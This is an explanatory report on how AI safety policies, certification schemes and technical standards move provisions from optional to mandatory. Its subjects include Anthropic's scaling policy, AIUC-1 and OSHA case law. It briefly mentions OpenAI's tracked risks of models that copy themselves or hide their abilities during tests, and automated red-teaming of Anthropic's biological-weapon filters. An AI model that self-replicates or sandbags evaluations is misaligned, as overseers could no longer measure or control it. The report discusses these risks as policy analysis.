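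Anthropic's conditional commitments deliberately leave a gap. One applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else. Another applies when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, and it requires Anthropic to match them or wait. Neither requires a delay if even one close competitor has weak measures, which is the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. The company states that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition holds.

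The policy's verbs don't reliably distinguish promises from goals. In its main table, Anthropic "will" achieve an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs its critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats. On the Anthropic Roadmap, the company "aims" to do this. A footnote explains that the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so readers should probably treat the project as a goal, though anyone who reads only the table would reasonably take it for a promise.

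### When the future arrives early

That ambiguity began to matter in November 2026. The "eyes on everything" project is part of the policy's plan for automated research, a threshold that Anthropic can reach in two ways. The first is that its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research or engineering. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a 9-fold gain, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

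*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the automation threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The Roadmap had described such automation as plausible "as soon as early 2027" and projected that most of its goals would be complete by then. On 10 November, the target date for "eyes on everything" was still seven weeks away.

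It is unclear whether Anthropic was behind schedule, because the policy's table has no deadline, the Roadmap's deadline had not passed, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It is equally unclear whether Anthropic had to get a full outside review. That review is compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have crossed it, so the company could meet the threshold without having a model that triggers the review. This makes less practical difference than it might seem, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was already reviewing parts of the reports.

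The threshold at which the plan starts was also difficult to apply. Anthropic revised the wording in April and again in July, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

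Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A company can evidently do more than its policy requires, but a voluntary pause is harder for outsiders to judge because the policy does not specify when it should end.

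Some of Anthropic's newer commitments are not in the policy. In a September essay, its chief executive committed the company to stronger outside assessment. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The policy's text had not changed since July. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) does put proposed legislation and Anthropic's voluntary actions under separate headings. Readers who want a full list of the company's promises now have to read the policy, the Roadmap, the announcements and the essays.

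### How the goals fared

Anthropic logs every change to the Roadmap and keeps the old wording in an archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals*. This makes it possible to compare what the company announced with what it did:

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
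| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" with little work on physical security |
| Beat outside testers at finding ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |

The most impressive result is on finding ways around safeguards. Anthropic compared an automated system with the people who had earned rewards for defeating its filters on biological weapons, using eight questions and three generations of filter. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months.

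The retired goal concerned alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public description of how its model Claude should behave. Anthropic kept it up to date and tested its models against it, but tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than planned. It also stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. Stopping them may be a sensible use of staff time. The policy names alignment as one of the four areas for which the Roadmap will describe concrete plans, but retiring the goal left the Roadmap without a dated alignment goal three weeks before Anthropic declared the research threshold met.

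In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that neither the "public goals" nor the "commitments" were commitments, since Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a good argument for safety. This criticism is fair for the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, but it applies less well to the procedural commitments, because anyone can check how many months pass between Risk Reports.

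### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework published in April 2025, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic takes the opposite approach, in which it may proceed by default but must wait in listed circumstances.

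The OpenAI framework also lists risks that the company isn't ready to regulate. These "research categories" include models that copy themselves and models that hide their abilities during tests. OpenAI studies these risks but hasn't set capability thresholds for them that would trigger safeguards. The categories resemble the transitory options in RISC-V, because the label shows that the company takes an issue seriously without implying that it has decided what to do.

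Google DeepMind made some of its text conditional on the rest of the industry a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The same list therefore served as both the company's plan and its advice to everyone else. Anthropic's format is clearer because it puts the company's plan and the industry-wide advice in separate columns.

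### A law that Australia did not pass

Governments also announce future directions, and firms have more reason to act on them because a government can make its plans compulsory. The *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2024, set out ten guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI, including risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The department wrote that the standard "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like", and gave this as one reason to adopt it.

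The department closely aligned the first nine guardrails with mandatory ones that the government was proposing for high-risk uses. The tenth voluntary guardrail called for organisations to consult the people their systems affect, while the tenth proposed mandatory one called for conformity assessment. Firms could prepare for that assessment by improving their records and tests. Although compliance was voluntary, much of the text already reads like law, with organisations that "must" complete risk assessments or keep an inventory of their AI systems.

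The proposed mandatory guardrails did not become law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on them until reviews had found gaps in existing law. In October the National AI Centre published new guidance that condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices. The government's National AI Plan, published that December, relied instead on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

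A firm that had adopted the standard only to prepare for the law had planned for a future that did not happen, though it would still have better records and tests, which customers or a court might value. The department had warned that the publication did not commit the government to any course of action. But it put that warning in a disclaimer beside the copyright notice, and put the expectation of legislation in the introduction, where far more people would read it.

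### What an announcement gains and costs

The strongest reason to announce a direction is that people can test it before it becomes binding. Early in planning its secure research environment, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. A requirement to build them by a fixed date would probably have been breached or hastily amended. With the project set as a goal instead, Anthropic gained useful information about costs and put some controls into use. Public goals can also help a large organisation by giving departments with different priorities a date to work towards.

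Firm requirements sometimes have to be relaxed. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. The revised policy extended the interval to six months, partly because the short deadline had led to rushed work. The old interval was too short, but the three-day delay was visible because the rule was precise.

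Announcing a plan can commit an organization to it too early. Anthropic's early policies sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It abandoned this promise in March 2025 because dangerous capabilities did not arrive in neat groups. Firms that build on an announced design have a similar problem, because having already paid for it gives them a reason to resist a better one.

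Delay is the more serious danger for safety. If half the logging committee wants to require tamper-proof logs and the other half objects to the cost, Annex A is an easy compromise. Supporters can say that the requirement is coming, opponents can carry on as before, and a regulator may hold back because the committee seems to be dealing with the problem. If tamper-proof storage is cheap and already works, the annex only postpones a requirement that the committee could have made immediately. If nobody yet knows how to build it reliably, an immediate requirement would cause good firms to fail the standard or encourage them to buy something that only looks secure. The decision should depend on whether firms can meet the requirement now and how much harm may occur while they wait. A committee that chooses to wait can require something weaker in the meantime, such as a record of who has permission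 to delete entries.

### A clearer Annex A

The committee could keep its idea about tamper-proof logs and avoid most of these problems by rewriting the annex:

- **Label.** Future direction: tamper-proof logs (informative).
- **Status.** Under study. Two operators are testing designs. The committee has not decided whether version 2.0 will require, recommend or omit them.
- **Owner.** The working group on log integrity, which accepts test results and objections.
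- **Review date.** By 1 March 2028 the committee will promote, revise or delete this annex and publish its reasons.
- **Conformance.** An operator can conform to version 1.0 without a tamper-proof log.

A label can make clear whether a statement about future plans is binding when its verbs do not. In October 2024 Anthropic described its planned deployment safeguards mostly with "will" and listed its planned security controls as instructions, such as "Implement" and "Require". It introduced both as "non-binding descriptions", so readers did not have to guess their status. From the status, the bank can tell whether its tamper-proof store is ahead of a likely requirement or just a private preference. The bank can send its results to the owner, who has to answer for the annex if nothing happens.

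The review date is the main protection against delay, as long as the committee must publish a decision even when it decides to do nothing. Anthropic wrote one of its newer goals this way. By 15 January 2027, it will publish either a proposal on managing the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to make one.

The conformance sentence helps only if it is true. The C committee could not truthfully have put one in its 2011 library clause, because a program with a function called "strength" already broke the rules. Before adding the sentence, an editor should run the deletion test on the whole annex, including any names it reserves and any reports it requires. If deleting any of the text changes a verdict, that text belongs with the requirements.

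## How optional provisions become mandatory

The logging committee has to decide what to do about tamper-proof logs by the review date in the rewritten Annex A, and tests by two operators may not provide much evidence. Other standards bodies gather more evidence by publishing a provision for trial use, so that engineers can use it before anyone is required to. Some have also written down the conditions under which an optional provision becomes mandatory. A requirement can also become optional when experience shows that it is too strict for some products.

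### Trial documents

The IETF publishes some specifications as Experimental RFCs. Under its process rules (RFC 2026; Bradner, 1996), these typically come from research or development work and are not on the track to becoming Internet Standards. An Experimental RFC can contain many MUSTs, but these apply only to people who choose to take part in the experiment.

SPF began this way. It is an anti-spam measure that lets the owner of an internet domain list, in general-purpose text records, the machines that may send its email. In 2006 the IETF could not choose between SPF and a rival called Sender ID, so it published both as Experimental and invited people to observe them for two years. Six years later, in RFC 6686 (2012), Murray Kucherawy reported that far more domains used SPF than Sender ID, and that hardly any used the special record type SPF's designers had created for it. SPF joined the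 standards track in 2014 without that record type.

W3C runs its trials inside the main document. When a specification reaches the stage where W3C invites developers to implement it, the working group can mark individual features "at risk". If too few browsers support a marked feature, the group can drop it without repeating the stage. The group that writes CSS, the language for styling web pages, normally wants two independent implementations of each feature. A developer who sees the label knows not to build a product around the feature yet.

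ISO and IEC have separate types of document for work that isn't ready to become a full International Standard:

| Document | When a committee uses it | Can it contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | To share data or describe the state of the art | No |
| Technical specification | The subject is still developing, or members can't yet agree on a full standard | Yes |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | The market needs something quickly | Yes |

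A company can therefore claim conformance to a technical specification or a PAS, but not to a technical report, which contains no requirements. Under the procedures in force until October 2026, committees normally reviewed technical specifications and PASs after three years. A PAS also has the six-year limit described earlier.

AI in functional safety shows how text can move from one type to another. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can handle the first with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for the second, but engineers can identify extra properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. For the third, nobody knows a sufficient set of properties and methods. The report also grades uses of AI, from systems that make safety decisions while a machine runs to systems that cannot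 affect safety.

None of this was binding, because it appeared in a technical report. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the material into requirements, with guidance and worked examples in two further parts. All three parts were still drafts in 2025, but the IEC committee revising IEC 61508 was already relying on them through a cross-reference in its draft of IEC 61508-1. A classification that was only informative in 2024 was therefore on course to affect conformance claims about three years later, although IEC's later description of the change seems to describe a looser link.

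ISO and IEC publish technical specifications partly to get feedback, so they expect to change them, whereas engineers expect a standard like IEC 61508 to stay the same for years. This causes a problem when a standard cites a technical specification. If it cites a dated edition, its users must follow that trial version until the standard is next revised. If it cites no date, the latest edition applies, and a change to the specification can alter what the standard requires without a vote on the standard itself.

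In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It adapts methods from ISO 26262 and a companion standard, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for use with machine-learning components. A carmaker can already claim conformance to it. ISO has until December 2030 to convert it into another type of document or let it lapse, and a car designed around it today could still be in production when that happens.

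### Tests for promotion

Bradner's 1996 rules had three levels on the standards track. To reach the middle one, a specification needed at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, that worked together. Every option and feature had to meet this requirement, and the working group had to remove any that didn't before the specification could advance.

Few specifications made the climb, and engineers deployed most of them widely anyway while they were still at the lowest level. In RFC 6410 (2011), Housley, Crocker and Burger merged the top two levels and set four conditions for becoming an Internet Standard:

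- At least two independent implementations work together, with widespread deployment and successful operational experience.
- The text has no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones.
- It has no unused features that greatly increase the complexity of implementing it.
- If implementers need a licence for a patent, at least two have obtained and used one separately and successfully.

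The 1996 rule required working groups to remove an unproven option even if it added no difficulty to implementation. Now they have to remove an unused feature only if it makes the standard much harder to implement, so a spare field that nobody fills can stay. These rules determine which options remain in a standard, but they do not turn a MAY into a MUST. To do that, a working group has to change the text and win consensus for the change. MCP's maintainers ask for less evidence, a single working client and server, before an extension becomes Stable.

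The IETF's conditions only partly fit safety provisions. Two programs that work together show that two teams interpreted the text the same way, but not that the feature prevents any harm. A safety feature can also look unused because the emergency it was designed for has not happened. A committee that applied the rule on unused features literally might delete the emergency-stop message from an agent protocol, so it would do better to count drills as use.

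For tamper-proof logs, the committee could ask two operators to build stores with different suppliers' technology and pay outsiders to try altering a record unnoticed. Two assessors could then examine each store separately. If the assessors disagreed, the committee would need to revise the wording before making the provision a requirement. It would be harder to establish whether such logs reduce harm, because the committee would need to know how often altered records had misled investigators. It might have to make the provision mandatory on weaker evidence than it would like, or choose a recommendation instead.

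### Code cases

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a different route for new methods. Its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code covers tanks and boilers that could explode, and many American states and other jurisdictions give it the force of law. A new edition comes out every two years. Between editions, a manufacturer that wants to use a material or method the code doesn't allow can ask ASME to permit it. If the committee agrees, it publishes a code case, a short document that permits the alternative under stated conditions.

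Code cases are optional, but a manufacturer that uses one must meet all of its conditions. It usually must also write the case number on the vessel's data report, so that the inspector and the buyer can see that it departed from the ordinary rules. Code Case 2235, for example, let manufacturers examine welds with ultrasound instead of radiography. ASME later added this alternative to the code itself.

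The code still accepted radiography, so ultrasound became a permanent option without becoming compulsory. This outcome is useful because it lets a safety committee recognise that a new method is as good as an old one without forcing firms to replace equipment that works.

A code case also differs from the recorded departures in IEC 61508, which each team justifies to its own assessor. ASME's committee examines the argument once, and every manufacturer can then rely on its decision. Regulators can still disagree with the committee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes lists of the nuclear code cases it accepts, sometimes with extra conditions, and those it does not accept.

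The bank in the logging example could use something similar. It fails because its data-protection office deletes all records after a year. It could ask the committee for a case that lets operators strip personal details from a record after a year and keep the rest for the remaining two. If the committee agreed, the bank could conform by changing its deletion settings, and other firms with the same problem could use the same case. The committee would also learn how many firms wanted the alternative before it wrote version 2.0.

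### IPsec in IPv6

IPsec encrypts and authenticates internet traffic packet by packet. When the IETF designed IPv6, the successor to IPv4, it required IPsec in every full implementation, starting with the first specification in 1995. The idea was attractive because any two devices could protect their traffic if every device had the same security built in.

In December 2011 the IETF reduced IPsec support from a requirement to a recommendation (a SHOULD) in RFC 6434, its revised list of what an IPv6 device needs. Jankiewicz, Loughney and Narten explained that other approaches to security could be justified for a range of devices. A sensor may have too little computing power for the full IPsec design, and security built into applications may adequately protect a device that runs only one or two of them. Web browsers, for instance, already relied on TLS.

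The old requirement had also achieved less than it seemed to, because it required support for IPsec but could not make anyone turn it on. Two devices must agree on secret keys before they can use IPsec, which is difficult for devices with no prior contact unless they share some way to establish identity. A manufacturer could therefore do the work of supporting IPsec without its customers getting any protection from it.

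After the demotion, the standard no longer guaranteed designers that the device at the other end supported IPsec. But manufacturers of small devices could now honestly claim conformance without it, though under Bradner's definition of SHOULD they are still expected to understand the implications before leaving it out. For AI standards, the case is a warning about requirements of the form "the system shall support X". For example, requiring an agent to support human approval has no effect if every customer turns approval off.

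### AIUC-1

The bodies described so far take years to make an optional provision mandatory. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, can do it in three months because it owns AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents, and revises it quarterly. When AIUC launched publicly in July 2025, Fortune (2025) described its business as a combination of standards, audits and insurance. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, announced that it was adding AIUC-1 certification to STAR, its public registry of providers' security credentials.

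AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the requirements and controls of the release dated 15 July. It lists 53 numbered requirements, 51 of them active and two that AIUC has retired. Each is a short instruction, such as "Implement real-time input filtering using automated moderation tools". Requirements are either mandatory or optional. The controls listed under each requirement are measures a firm can show an auditor. Core controls are headed "Control shoulds" and supplemental ones "Control mays".

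| Domain | Active requirements | Core controls | Supplemental controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Security | 10 | 25 | 17 |
| Safety | 12 | 29 | 12 |
| Reliability | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Accountability | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| Society | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **51** | **118** | **66** |

Readers used to ISO's "should" could easily misread the headings. In AIUC-1, the "shoulds" are expected of any firm that has to meet the requirement, and only the "mays" are left to its choice. The term "optional requirement" is also a contradiction in this report's vocabulary. Such a requirement works like an optional extension, because a firm can leave it out but has to meet its core controls after selecting it.

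AIUC can therefore make a whole requirement mandatory or move a single control from supplemental to core. A control can also be supplemental within an optional requirement. Before 2026, AIUC-1 had a separate requirement to share transparency reports. AIUC merged it into a broader requirement on transparency documents, which AIUC describes as optional, and the controls on sharing those documents are supplemental. A firm can therefore select the requirement and write the documents without showing them to any customer.

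More surprisingly, the requirement to let users pause, stop or redirect an agent is also optional, as is the requirement to flag high-risk outputs for human review. Human approval for sensitive tool calls is a supplemental control. Yet in the main part of the same filing, AIUC urges banks to let staff pause an agent and to test whether this works. It also recommends records detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. AIUC-1 makes logging an agent's tool calls a core control, but capturing the full chain of its actions is supplemental.

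AIUC may have good reasons for the difference. Its advice to the Financial Stability Board concerned high-risk uses in banks, whereas AIUC-1 also has to suit a company whose agent answers questions about parcel deliveries. The mandatory failure plans mention the ability to freeze a system as an example. Still, a bank that buys a certified agent can't assume the agent has the controls AIUC recommends for banks.

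Tamper-evident logs, which are similar to the idea in Annex A, are another supplemental control. AIUC describes records that nobody can change or delete once created, kept in a sequence that reveals any gaps. The text does not indicate whether these logs will become core, whereas designers know that RISC-V's development options are due to become mandatory.

### Changes during 2026

AIUC's first revision of the year reduced the number of requirements. Besides the merger on transparency, it folded a requirement to document approvals for system changes into the one on assigning accountability. Aguardic, a compliance vendor, counted 49 requirements afterwards, including seven on data and privacy and nine on security. AIUC kept the retired numbers in the list and noted where their content went, so readers can still understand old audit reports that cite them. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide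 from the security testing vendor Mindgard, says the January revision also introduced many controls for voice agents, which were spreading quickly at the time.

During 2026 AIUC also changed third-party access monitoring, requirement E009, from optional to mandatory. A firm must now log connections to its system by outside software and people. The core controls cover who connected, when, for how long, from which IP address and what they used. The argument for the change is strong, since an agent may work with a dozen outside services, and an investigator who doesn't know which of them had access has little to start from. The requirement is also practical, because ordinary security products already do this logging and an auditor can check the settings and a sample of records.

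The promotion did not cover alerts about unusual access, such as repeated failed logins or a sudden rise in requests, which are still supplemental. A certified firm could therefore have a complete record of a break-in that nobody noticed. Similarly, ETSI required operators to log actions but only recommended that they analyse the logs. Both choices are understandable, because it is much easier to check that a log exists than to judge whether a firm's alerts are effective.

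By the July release, AIUC had added two requirements that matter most for coding agents, which brought the total back to 51. One covers passwords, access keys and other secrets. Its core controls include detecting secrets that users paste into a prompt and keeping them out of the code an agent writes. The other requires safe patterns in generated code. For example, an agent should check that a software package exists before telling a program to install it, because models sometimes invent package names, which attackers can then register.

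AIUC decides which requirements apply to an agent based on its capabilities, design and setting. A sales agent that never writes code should therefore not have to meet the requirements for generated code. Those requirements are conditional, like the IETF's rules on trailers.

### What a twelve-month certificate means

AIUC published another revision in October 2026. Suppose the recruitment agency had its screening agent certified on 1 August, against the July revision. According to Mindgard, a certificate lasts 12 months if the agent passes a technical test every quarter. If AIUC keeps to its schedule, it will publish three more revisions, in January, April and July 2027, before the certificate expires. A customer who checks the certificate in June 2027 will find it valid, though three newer revisions will have come out since the audit.

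The same reasoning applies roughly to the whole scheme, assuming that firms renew evenly through the year and that auditors use the release in force on the day of the certificate. The average certificate is then six months old and, with a release every three months, two releases behind. The share of certificates based on the current release rises from zero when it comes out to a quarter just before the next one, and averages one in eight. The share is higher if the scheme is growing, because more of its certificates are new. But Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), an account by the first accredited auditor, puts the whole process at four to eight weeks for most firms, so some certificates may already be a release behind on the day they begin.

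Being two releases behind may not matter much. An agent that doesn't write code lost little by missing the requirement on generated code. It matters more when an optional requirement becomes mandatory, as E009 did. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to also ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. The quarterly tests attack the running agent, so AIUC can add a new kind of attack and reach every certified product within about three months. But these tests are unlikely to reveal whether a firm logs third-party access, which an auditor has to check in the firm's records. A firm that left out E009 when it was optional could probably keep its certificate for up to a year after the change.

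Firms need some time to build what a new requirement calls for, and other schemes allow longer than AIUC's maximum of one year. Conformance to an old version of ISO/IEC 18974, on the security of open-source software, remains valid for 18 months after a new version appears, according to OpenChain Project's *§4.4.2 Duration*. For ISO 55001, a standard for managing physical assets, UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, gives certifiers three years to move their clients to the 2024 edition, and certificates to the previous edition become invalid on 31 July 2027. AIUC's customers also face a new text every quarter, whereas a certificate holder under ISO 55001 faces one change with a known deadline.

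Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no grace period or procedure for fixing problems after a failed quarterly test. A firm that has promised its customers it will stay certified can't tell from the published rules whether it would lose its certificate immediately after one failure.

In its filing, AIUC suggests that a bank's record of an assessment could name the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, any open findings, and the changes that would call for a new assessment, such as a new model, new tools or wider permissions. If every AIUC-1 certificate carried the same details, a buyer could see whether the audit came before or after E009 became mandatory, and whether the firm had since replaced the model.

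### Who profits from the certificate

Zeltser's main criticism concerns incentives. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites Zack Korman, a security researcher, who has argued that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

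The certified firm has a good deal of influence too. It chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the service, which Schellman also offers. The firm also decides which agent to submit, and Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, so it could presumably add one to its own standard. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a sales-coaching product, describes certification as covering a specific AI system or product, so a buyer has to check that the certified product is the one being sold.

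Schellman's description of the process points to a further conflict of interest, which Zeltser does not mention. AIUC's staff look for gaps in a firm's controls, help the firm close them, and then run the technical tests. Schellman says that it acts only as an independent assessor and gives no advice. That separates the auditor from this work, but AIUC still tests a system it helped to prepare. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard CEN-CENELEC prefer for outside assessment of high-risk AI, bars a certification body from offering consultancy to its clients, and AIUC's help with missing controls would probably count as consultancy. Six of the 51 requirements also call for third-party testing, most of them at least every three months, and firms appear to meet these through AIUC's own quarterly tests.

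AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify carefully, because AIUC would lose money directly if certified agents caused losses. Rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to pay when bonds they had rated highly defaulted. The reply has some merit, but Mindgard explains that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, and a partner insurer pays the claims. AIUC earns commission on the premiums, and some of that commission may depend on low losses. If it certified unsafe agents, AIUC would therefore lose future income and perhaps its partner, but it would not pay the claims itself. It also receives its fees and commission long before most claims are made.

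AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and asked it not to prescribe any particular certification scheme. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". The filing is more candid than most vendors' filings, but AIUC still has a conflict of interest.

Zeltser is less convincing when he writes that documentation alone can satisfy controls in the safety and society domains. This is true of the society domain, where the only core control against catastrophic misuse is a set of test results from the underlying model's developer. But three of the twelve requirements in the safety domain call for outside testing every quarter.

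The same incentives affect which controls become mandatory. Making a control mandatory raises the price of certification and may drive away customers, but it protects AIUC's commission if it prevents claims. Insurance also lets AIUC encourage a control without requiring it. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, told Fortune that the financial incentive was the point, with prices that reflect how safe a system is. A firm might then add human approval for sensitive tool calls to lower its premium. After enough claims, AIUC could compare the losses of firms with and without that control and publish the figures when it proposed making the control mandatory. Firms that volunteer for extra controls are probably more careful in other ways too, so the control might not explain all of the difference in losses.

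## What law makes of optional text

AIUC made third-party access monitoring mandatory by editing its own standard. A government can change the legal force of a provision without changing its wording, for example by copying the standard into a regulation. Courts may then have to decide whether a committee's advice has become a legal duty. American courts faced this question in the 1970s, after the federal government had hurriedly adopted many industry safety rules.

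### From "should" to "shall"

In 1970 Congress authorized the Secretary of Labor to set mandatory workplace safety standards, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. The Secretary normally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it. To protect workers sooner, Congress let the Secretary, for the first two years, skip those steps when adopting a "national consensus standard", one that the people affected had already substantially agreed on.

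Many of these standards came from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that used "shall" for mandatory rules and "should" for advice. OSHA copied some of the advice word for word and elsewhere changed "should" to "shall". It treated both versions as mandatory, and employers challenged this.

In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper Corp* (1977), the Tenth Circuit held that the Secretary of Labor could not turn advice in an ANSI standard into a rule without the usual rulemaking process. In November 1974, a repairman at a copper smelter in Magna, Utah, fell from a plank he had set up to reach a leak 10 to 11 feet above the ground. The plank had no guardrails. A judge fined the company $350 for breaking OSHA's scaffold rules, including one that guardrails "shall be installed" on high platforms. OSHA had taken that rule from an ANSI standard that said "should". The appeal judges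 rejected the Secretary's argument that the change was a formality because the law obliged employers to comply with every standard he adopted, whether it said "shall" or "should".

In the Third Circuit case *Marshall v. Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel Company* (1978), OSHA had kept the word "should" from an ANSI code but enforced it as "shall" against the owner of old overhead cranes with unguarded moving parts. The ANSI code said that owners "should" modify existing cranes to meet the new rules unless this was uneconomic and the crane already complied in substance. The judges accepted that OSHA had meant its version to be mandatory, so they looked at what ANSI's committee had meant. Eight other rules in the code had a similar exception, and seven of them used "shall". The committee had evidently chosen "should" deliberately, to make the rule on existing cranes advisory.

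The judges saw no difference between replacing the word "should" and reading it as mandatory. OSHA could lawfully adopt the standard without proposing it and taking comments only because the affected people had already agreed to it, and a steelmaker that accepted "should" had not agreed to rebuild its cranes. OSHA could still make the provision mandatory, but it had to take those steps first.

### Advice that shielded employers

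These defeats left OSHA in a worse position than if it had never adopted the advice. American employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them, even where no specific standard applies. OSHA had used "should" provisions as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard. But the commission that hears employers' challenges ruled that, while a "should" provision remained in force, OSHA could not use the general duty against the hazard it addressed, even though the provision itself was not binding.

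The deletion test therefore gives different results for the two documents. Deleting a piece of advice from ANSI's standard would not change which firms conformed to it, but deleting the same sentence from OSHA's rules could expose an employer to a penalty.

OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) revoked 153 of 194 advisory provisions, or 79%. Of the 58 comments OSHA received on the plan, 22 generally supported it and 18 opposed it. Twelve of the opponents wanted OSHA to convert every "should" to "shall" through the full procedure. OSHA's advisory committee had asked the agency to wait until it could propose mandatory replacements where needed.

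OSHA kept the other 41 provisions. It listed 31 as useful guidance and 14 as part of a mandatory provision or necessary to understand one, so four appear to be on both lists. One of the provisions it kept was a footnote to a table of noise limits. Shell Oil had warned that deleting the footnote would remove the 140-decibel limit on sudden noises. OSHA admitted that it would still have trouble enforcing the provisions it kept, and expected to replace them with mandatory rules later.

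When a regulation refers to an outside standard instead of copying it, only the standard's mandatory provisions become law under OSHA's *Incorporation by reference*. The advice remains in the industry's document, but an employer can't use it as a defense. An article from ASSP, an association of safety professionals, says that "should" provisions are often important to safety and that employers should follow nearly all of them.

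A legislature could repeat OSHA's mistake with AI by copying the whole logging standard into law, including the recommended quarterly outside review. After an accident, an operator that had never held a review could argue that the government had considered requiring one and decided only to recommend it. A law that adopted clauses 1 and 2 by number would leave less room for that argument.

### Appendices that depend on the town

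The International Building Code is a model code that American states and cities can adopt as law. Its main text applies wherever a government adopts it, but section *101.2 Scope* sets a separate rule for appendices: "Provisions in the appendices shall not apply unless specifically adopted."

Olathe, Kansas, used this rule in *Subsection [A] 101.2.1 Amended*, which adopts by name the appendices on the board of appeals, farm buildings and supplementary accessibility requirements. A builder in Olathe must follow the farm buildings appendix, but a builder in a neighbouring town could ignore it if its council had adopted only the main code.

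At ISO, the committee decides whether an annex is normative. Here the drafters supply text that is ready to become law, and each council decides whether it applies. The result of the deletion test therefore depends on the town as well as the standard, since removing the farm appendix changes nothing in a town that never adopted it. A firm that works in twenty towns may have to read twenty ordinances, but a dispute like the one over the cranes is unlikely because each council has named the appendices it wants.

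### How an EU standard gains legal effect

The EU's AI Act sets out, in general terms, the results that high-risk AI systems must achieve. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. They remain voluntary, but a standard can gain legal effect in five steps:

1. **Request.** The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that support particular articles of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, including risk management, logging and human oversight.
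2. **Drafting.** The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the text with experts from national standards bodies. Those bodies comment on the draft and then vote on it. Commission representatives attend meetings but don't draft.
3. **Mapping.** An annex whose label begins with Z matches clauses of the standard to articles of the Act. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.
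4. **Citation.** The Commission reviews the finished standard. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
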